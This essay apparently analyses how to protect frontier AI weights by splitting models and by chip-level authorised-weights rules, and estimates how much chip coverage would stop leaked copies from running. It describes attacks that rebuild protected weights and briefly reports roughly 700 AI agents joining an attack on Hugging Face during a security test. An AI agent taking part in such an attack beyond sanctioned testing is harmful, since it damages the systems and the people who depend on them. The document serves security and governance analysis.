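Rebuilding a single missing layer could take far less compute than training the whole model. DeepSeek's training run for V3, which has the same size and structure as R1, took about 115,000 chip-days. If the compute needed for rebuilding were proportional to the number of layers, one layer would take about 1,900 chip-days, or four months on 16 chips. The true figure could be much lower, because the rest of the model is already trained and limits what the missing layer can be. It could also be higher, or the replacement might never be as good as the original. Nobody has published a measurement for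 a model of this size.

Attackers in the published tests had much less than that. Refael and colleagues retrained Phi-2 with ten passes over Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 short examples. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 1.4 trillion tokens Microsoft used to train the model. They also used LoRA instead of retraining all the weights.

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) reports a different test, on Llama-3-8B. The team wiped some protected weights and tried to rebuild them by imitating the original model's output. The rebuilt model had a perplexity of 257, against 13 for the original (lower is better). Such results suggest that a low-effort attempt would fail, but they don't show whether a determined one could succeed.

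A state could be a very determined attacker. In discussing safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, Scher and Thiergart point out that most research assumes an attacker with less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A government trying to evade a treaty might use more than 100 per cent if it could do so secretly. With that much compute it could train its own model instead, so even a perfect split could not keep the capability from such a government. The split could still force the government to use as much compute as the original training took.

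A thief may also be satisfied with a partly recovered model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes CoreGuard, a method meant to protect a model's general abilities, because a thief could use a stolen model as a base for other tasks. A model that had lost a tenth of its accuracy might still be better than anything the thief could get legally.

The largest models in the tests described here have 8 billion weights. R1 has about 84 times as many and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 350 times as many, and both are mixture-of-experts models, which these tests did not cover. It isn't clear how model size would affect protection. A larger model has more places to hide a secret part, but it may also have more redundancy to make up for a missing part. Developers could find out fairly cheaply by testing these methods on the large open models.

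### What splitting would change for unlocked chips

Splitting the model would let non-participating chips do most of the computation while the protected part controlled whether the output was useful, so incomplete coverage would matter less. A developer could use A100s or Trainium servers without putting a complete plaintext copy of the weights on them, and a thief who copied their memory would have only the exposed part. Unlike an authorised-weights rule, splitting does not rely on the chips that do most of the computation to block anything.

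It would also make revocation useful again. After a theft, the developer could stop the protected part from answering the stolen copies.

Splitting would not protect the complete model at the developer's site, where it exists at least until training ends. A thief who took it from there, or who stole both parts, could run it on any suitable chip. Splitting also would not stop someone with ordinary access from training another model on the model's answers. Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defence against that, only measures such as limiting the number of requests.

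*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) includes DistilLock's kind of protection among the hardware defences for open-weight models. But this protection would change what publishing a model means, because users could download the file but would still need permission to run it. Whoever ran the protected part could withdraw that permission from everyone at once. China suspected NVIDIA's chips of containing a similar remote shutdown, so it would be unlikely to accept the arrangement unless it shared control of the monitored site.

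## How complete must chip coverage be?

Unless a developer splits its model in one of these ways, a leaked copy will run on any chip that does not enforce an authorised-weights rule. The number of such chips limits what a thief can do. Negotiators would probably set a percentage target for coverage, but even a very high percentage can leave enough non-enforcing chips to run thousands of copies.

Let *S* be the world's stock of AI computing power in H100-equivalents, *c* the coverage, and *k* the H100-equivalents needed to run one copy. If every participating chip enforces the rule, the number of copies that can run outside the scheme is

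(1 − *c*) × *S* ÷ *k*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s can hold DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits per weight, with room for users' conversations. At that size, 99 per cent coverage would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents outside the lock, enough for 12,500 copies, and 99.9 per cent would leave enough for 1,250. To leave too few for even one copy, fewer than 16 of the 20 million could be outside, which would require coverage above 99.99992 per cent.

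Without an authorised-weights rule, the whole stock could run 1.25 million copies, whatever the coverage.

### A growing stock

Not all of those 20 million were running at the end of 2025, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. But the others were on their way to data centres, so a scheme would have to cover them too.

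The stock has grown since then. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, the peak 8-bit computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Starting from about 12 million H100-equivalents, it would have reached about 31 million by mid-2026.

The total is probably well above 40 million H100-equivalents by now. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists shipments of about 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would ship about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million by the end of the year. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use Epoch AI's trend to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028 in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.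 Most new chips count as more than one H100-equivalent, so 200 million is a cautious figure for the last row below.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Machine that runs one copy | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies that 1% of the stock can run | Share outside must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | R1 on 16 H100s | 16 | 7,500 | 1.3 per million |
| 20 million | R1 on 16 H100s | 16 | 12,500 | 0.8 per million |
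| 31 million | R1 on 16 H100s | 16 | 19,400 | 0.5 per million |
| 31 million | Kimi K3 on 24 H100s | 24 | 12,900 | 0.8 per million |
| 31 million | R1 on 16 A100s | 5 | 62,000 | 0.2 per million |
| 31 million | R1 on 8 H20s | 1.2 | 258,000 | 0.04 per million |
| 200 million | R1 on 16 H100s | 16 | 125,000 | 0.08 per million |

The last column gives the share of chips that must be covered to leave too few outside the lock to run one copy of the model. No inspector could confirm that coverage had reached any of these shares. Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to establish the size of the stock to within several million H100-equivalents, let alone locate the last sixteen.

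The type of chip left outside can matter more than the size of the stock. The H20, for example, has plenty of memory but little computing power. Epoch AI's quarterly data show sales of about 963,000 H20s in 2024. They count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 per cent of the 20 million, so a scheme that covered every other chip could report coverage above 99 per cent. But eight H20s can hold a copy of R1, so the uncovered chips could run about 120,000 copies, rather than the 9,000 estimated at 16 H100-equivalents per copy.

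These totals also leave out gaming cards and CPU servers, which could still run slow copies.

### How many agents can one copy serve?

One running copy of a model can serve hundreds of AI agents at once. An agent is a model working through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. The agents share one set of weights in memory, but each needs its own space for the text it has read and written so far.

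Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves 780 GB for the agents' stored text, known as the KV cache. The cache takes up about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, so an agent with a history of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB, and there is room for about 170 such agents. With 25,000 tokens each, there is room for nearly 900.

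The 170 agents would work at a tolerable speed. With the memory full, the chips would have to read all 1,280 GB to produce one more token for every agent. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to real tests and found that the systems used about 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per step. On those figures, each agent would get about 12 tokens per second. Guessing several tokens ahead can triple the speed at this stage, which would give each agent about 35 tokens per second.

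A newer machine can serve far more people. On a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, total output keeps rising until about 870 people are using K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, or 130 with prompts of 25,000. More people can use the rack beyond that point, but total output stays the same, so each gets an answer more slowly.

Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide capacity by the number of racks gives a figure for how many agents one rack can support at an acceptable speed. About 48,000 such racks had been sold by the end of 2025. Together they could produce 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, one rack could support about 12,000, 3,600 or 300 agents respectively.

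The number falls so steeply because Epoch AI assumes the rack processes the whole prompt again for every 1,000 tokens of output. An agent that keeps its earlier text in memory avoids most of that work, as in the estimate for 16 H100s. Agents also spend time waiting for commands to finish, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a security test the month before. If a model like K2.6 had run these agents, with 128,000 tokens of stored text each, they would have needed about four copies of the model on 64 H100s. Without stored text, they would have needed two to three racks, or about 420 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's model may well be larger than K2.6, which would raise both numbers, but even ten times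 as many chips would be a tiny part of the world's stock.

### The coverage needed against each kind of misuse

The largest AI developers use thousands of times more computing power than those agents would have needed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, had the least of the five developers in the study, at 615,000.

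The table compares these scales with the stock of 20 million at the end of 2025, assuming that an authorised-weights rule is in force and that one thief could use all the residual compute.

| Use of the leaked model | H100-equivalents needed | Coverage needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of R1, for a small group | 16 | 99.99992% |
| 700 agents | 64 to 420 | 99.9997% to 99.998% |
| 10,000 agents | 930 to 6,000 | 99.995% to 99.97% |
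| A fleet the size of SpaceXAI's | 615,000 | 97% |
| A fleet the size of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 91% |

The gap between the third and fourth rows is wide. Coverage of 95 per cent would leave a million H100-equivalents uncovered, too few to match OpenAI but enough for millions of agents. Raising coverage to 99 per cent would rule out a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's but make no practical difference to someone who wanted to run 10,000 agents. Covering another tenth of the remaining chips would therefore do little against small groups unless it made the last few hundred or thousand chips hard to buy or rent.

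OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A thief with the finished model could skip the research, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to run a service the size of OpenAI's. Preventing this would require coverage of about 96 per cent.

Lower coverage might be enough against a private company. If 4 million H100-equivalents stayed outside the lock, they would belong to many owners, most of whom would already be using them. To match OpenAI's compute, a thief would have to gather almost half of them without anyone noticing. But a government could order owners in its territory to hand over their chips, so the risk from a state depends mainly on the residual compute within its borders.

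The 91 per cent figure would also change over time. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If those rates continue, OpenAI's share will grow, and a scheme could leave a larger percentage of the stock outside without letting anyone match OpenAI. However, coverage would have to rise to about 97 per cent by the end of 2026 to keep a thief below the computing power OpenAI had in 2025. The right target depends on whether the danger is that a thief catches up with the leading developer or passes a fixed level of capability.

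### Where coverage would stop

The first 70 per cent of coverage would be the easiest to achieve, because five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An authorised-weights rule on all of their chips would still leave 5.8 million H100-equivalents uncovered, more than three times OpenAI's fleet.

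Many of the chips that the rule must cover are not used for the models it protects. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller language models or serve cloud customers. Only the few companies that run a frontier model need to cooperate to encrypt it, but stopping a leaked copy from running elsewhere also requires the cooperation of chip owners who have no frontier weights to lose.

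If a chipmaker with a share *h* of new capacity stays out, coverage of new chips cannot exceed 1 − *h*. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 2.9 per cent of the total, according to Voronoi. Its expected output of 880,000 in 2026 would be about 2.7 per cent of the 33 million calculated above. Without Huawei, coverage of new chips could not exceed about 97 per cent. Huawei's 2026 output could run 55,000 copies of R1 at 16 H100-equivalents per copy, and considerably more if the count were based on the chips' memory.

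That ceiling may rise without making anyone safer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA makes about two thirds of the world's new capacity, so Huawei's share of that capacity would be less than 1 per cent, and the ceiling would be above 99 per cent. But its share would be smaller mainly because NVIDIA would be making many more chips, and Huawei could still make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028.

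Huawei's output could also be higher. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach 11 per cent of NVIDIA's if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028. The ceiling would then fall to about 93 per cent.

The ceiling is lower still if every chip in China stays outside the lock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is many times the estimate for 2024 alone, and would be roughly a third of China's total. That implies China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10 per cent of the world's stock.

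ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total, about 2.7 million from a count of supply and 2.8 million from an estimate of demand. The supply figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which a lock might cover. The demand figure is based on an assumed chip utilisation of 20 per cent. ChinaTalk's own range of 10 to 30 per cent would give 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the close agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right. With 2 to 2.8 million outside the lock, coverage could not exceed 86 to 90 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025.

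Two million H100-equivalents is more than OpenAI had. If the Chinese government were willing to take these chips from the companies using them, it could run a stolen model at the scale of a leading lab, even if the lock covered every other chip in the world.

An exemption for training would leave more chips unrestricted than Huawei's absence would, because chips licensed for training could also run leaked weights. The five developers in Epoch AI's study had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. If half of that was for research, as at OpenAI, the exemption would cover about 15 per cent of the world's stock. Inspectors would know where those chips were, which would limit the exemption's value to an outside thief. It would still help an insider, or a government that could give the developer orders.

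### More work from the same chips

A fixed number of chips can do more each year as software and models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Some of that decline comes from newer chips, which would not help someone relying on old A100s, but smaller models and better software would. A thief could train a small model on the stolen model's answers, or use methods that others had published.

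Suppose these improvements let the same chips do three times as much each year, a modest rate compared with Epoch AI's range. After two years, 200,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 1.8 million today, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. To stop the chips outside from doing more work every year, the scheme would have to cut their number by two-thirds annually. If the world's stock also grew 2.6-fold each year, the share outside would have to fall by a factor of 7.8 annually, from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent after one year and 0.016 per cent after two. Required coverage would rise from 99 per cent to 99.98 per cent over the two years.

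New hardware partly offsets this, because its capacity to run agents is improving faster than H100-equivalents indicate. An Epoch AI index measures how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in memory. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200. Blackwells made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73 per cent of its capacity for agents.

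A scheme that enrolled only the Blackwells would therefore have either 50 or 73 per cent coverage, depending on the measure. The higher figure is the better guide to how many agents the remaining chips could run. Neither figure is much help in judging whether those chips could run a single copy, since old A100s and H20s are good enough for that. The index is also calculated from chip specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half the predicted output.

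### Do small amounts of unregistered computing power matter?

Aarne and Petrie think small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not prevent governance of the most powerful models, which they consider the greatest source of risk to international security.

In their view, more efficient methods would not change this, because a method that helps a small cluster usually helps a large one too. A scheme therefore has to govern the frontier as it moves, but does not have to keep any fixed capability out of reach forever. If the models that small clusters could run proved more dangerous than expected, states could tighten the limits on those clusters.

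Scher and Thiergart are more worried about small sites. They write that states may have to monitor "even relatively small data centers", because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Spreading the work over many sites would also help a government hide that it was breaking an agreement. For the same reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Coverage of 99 per cent at the end of 2025 would have left uncovered computing power equal to 40 sites with 5,000 H100s each.

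These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the authors have different adversaries in mind. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with a state secretly training a forbidden model. When Aarne and Petrie dismiss small amounts of computing power, they are mostly thinking of criminals or terrorists who cannot get powerful weights. They also accept that training across several data centres might work.

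For secret training, Scher and Thiergart's caution seems justified. The 200,000 H100-equivalents that 99 per cent coverage would miss are about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A state that could collect a large share of them could train a powerful model, though not necessarily one as good as the best models.

Neither argument settles what happens after a leak. Scher and Thiergart call a site with 5,000 H100s relatively small, but it could run about 300 copies of R1, which would make it very large for running a leaked model. One measure they favour would limit the data passing between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups could not train together efficiently but could still answer text requests. Even if this worked as intended, a group of 128 H100s could run eight copies of R1, or about 1,400 K2.6 agents with long histories, which is twice as many agents as joined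 the attack on Hugging Face.

Scher and Thiergart recognise that agreements may later have to cover inference too. For that, they suggest closely monitoring data centres and securing them well enough to keep the weights inside. Aarne and Petrie also rely on protecting the weights. Both proposals therefore depend on preventing a leak, and if the weights do leak, the number of chips outside the lock determines how bad the consequences are.

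Aarne and Petrie are probably right that a few per cent of the world's chips would not be enough to overtake the leading developers. Their argument is weaker for an attack by several hundred agents, which would need only a few dozen to a few hundred H100s. Whether society can tolerate that risk depends on how quickly the leading developers turn their advantage into working defences, not on whether coverage is 97 or 99 per cent.

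### What is left to protect when open models are four months behind?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a non-participating chip, so someone who wants a powerful model does not always have to steal one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. If a closed model stays locked, a small group with its own server therefore has to wait about four months for similar general abilities.

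The delay is longer for hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the leading open-weight model in October 2026 and was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. The delay is longer still for people with little hardware. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU lag by a year or less.

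A theft also takes time, which reduces its value. A thief who obtained a closed model's weights three months after its release would have about one month before an open model caught up in general ability, and three or four months before one caught up in hacking. Stealing a model before its release would be worth more, because the comparison with open models leaves out unreleased systems.

This limits the value of covering the last few chips. Raising coverage from 99 to 99.9999 per cent would mainly affect people who want a handful of copies. Many of them could wait for an open model, or run the stolen one on a CPU server that the scheme did not cover. Searching for every old A100 would be a very expensive way to delay them by a few months. Better security at the developer could achieve the same delay without the search.

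A lead of a few months can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer could give defenders early access so they can fix the worst flaws before a similar open model appears. If progress sped up, the same four-month lag would also mean a larger difference in ability. And open models can be much further behind than average in a particular skill, such as one useful for making weapons.

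The lag could also grow if open developers decided to keep their best models private, or if governments stopped them from publishing. A lock would then protect a longer lead, which would strengthen the case for wider coverage. If open developers caught up completely, encryption would have little left to protect except unreleased models.

Coverage also has a use that doesn't depend on the lag. An authorised-weights rule could block a dangerous open model as well as a stolen one. If the rule covered 97 per cent of the world's computing power, nobody could run a blocked model on the scale of a leading laboratory. But the rule would also stop harmless uses of the model, and if China stayed out, anyone with chips there could still run it.
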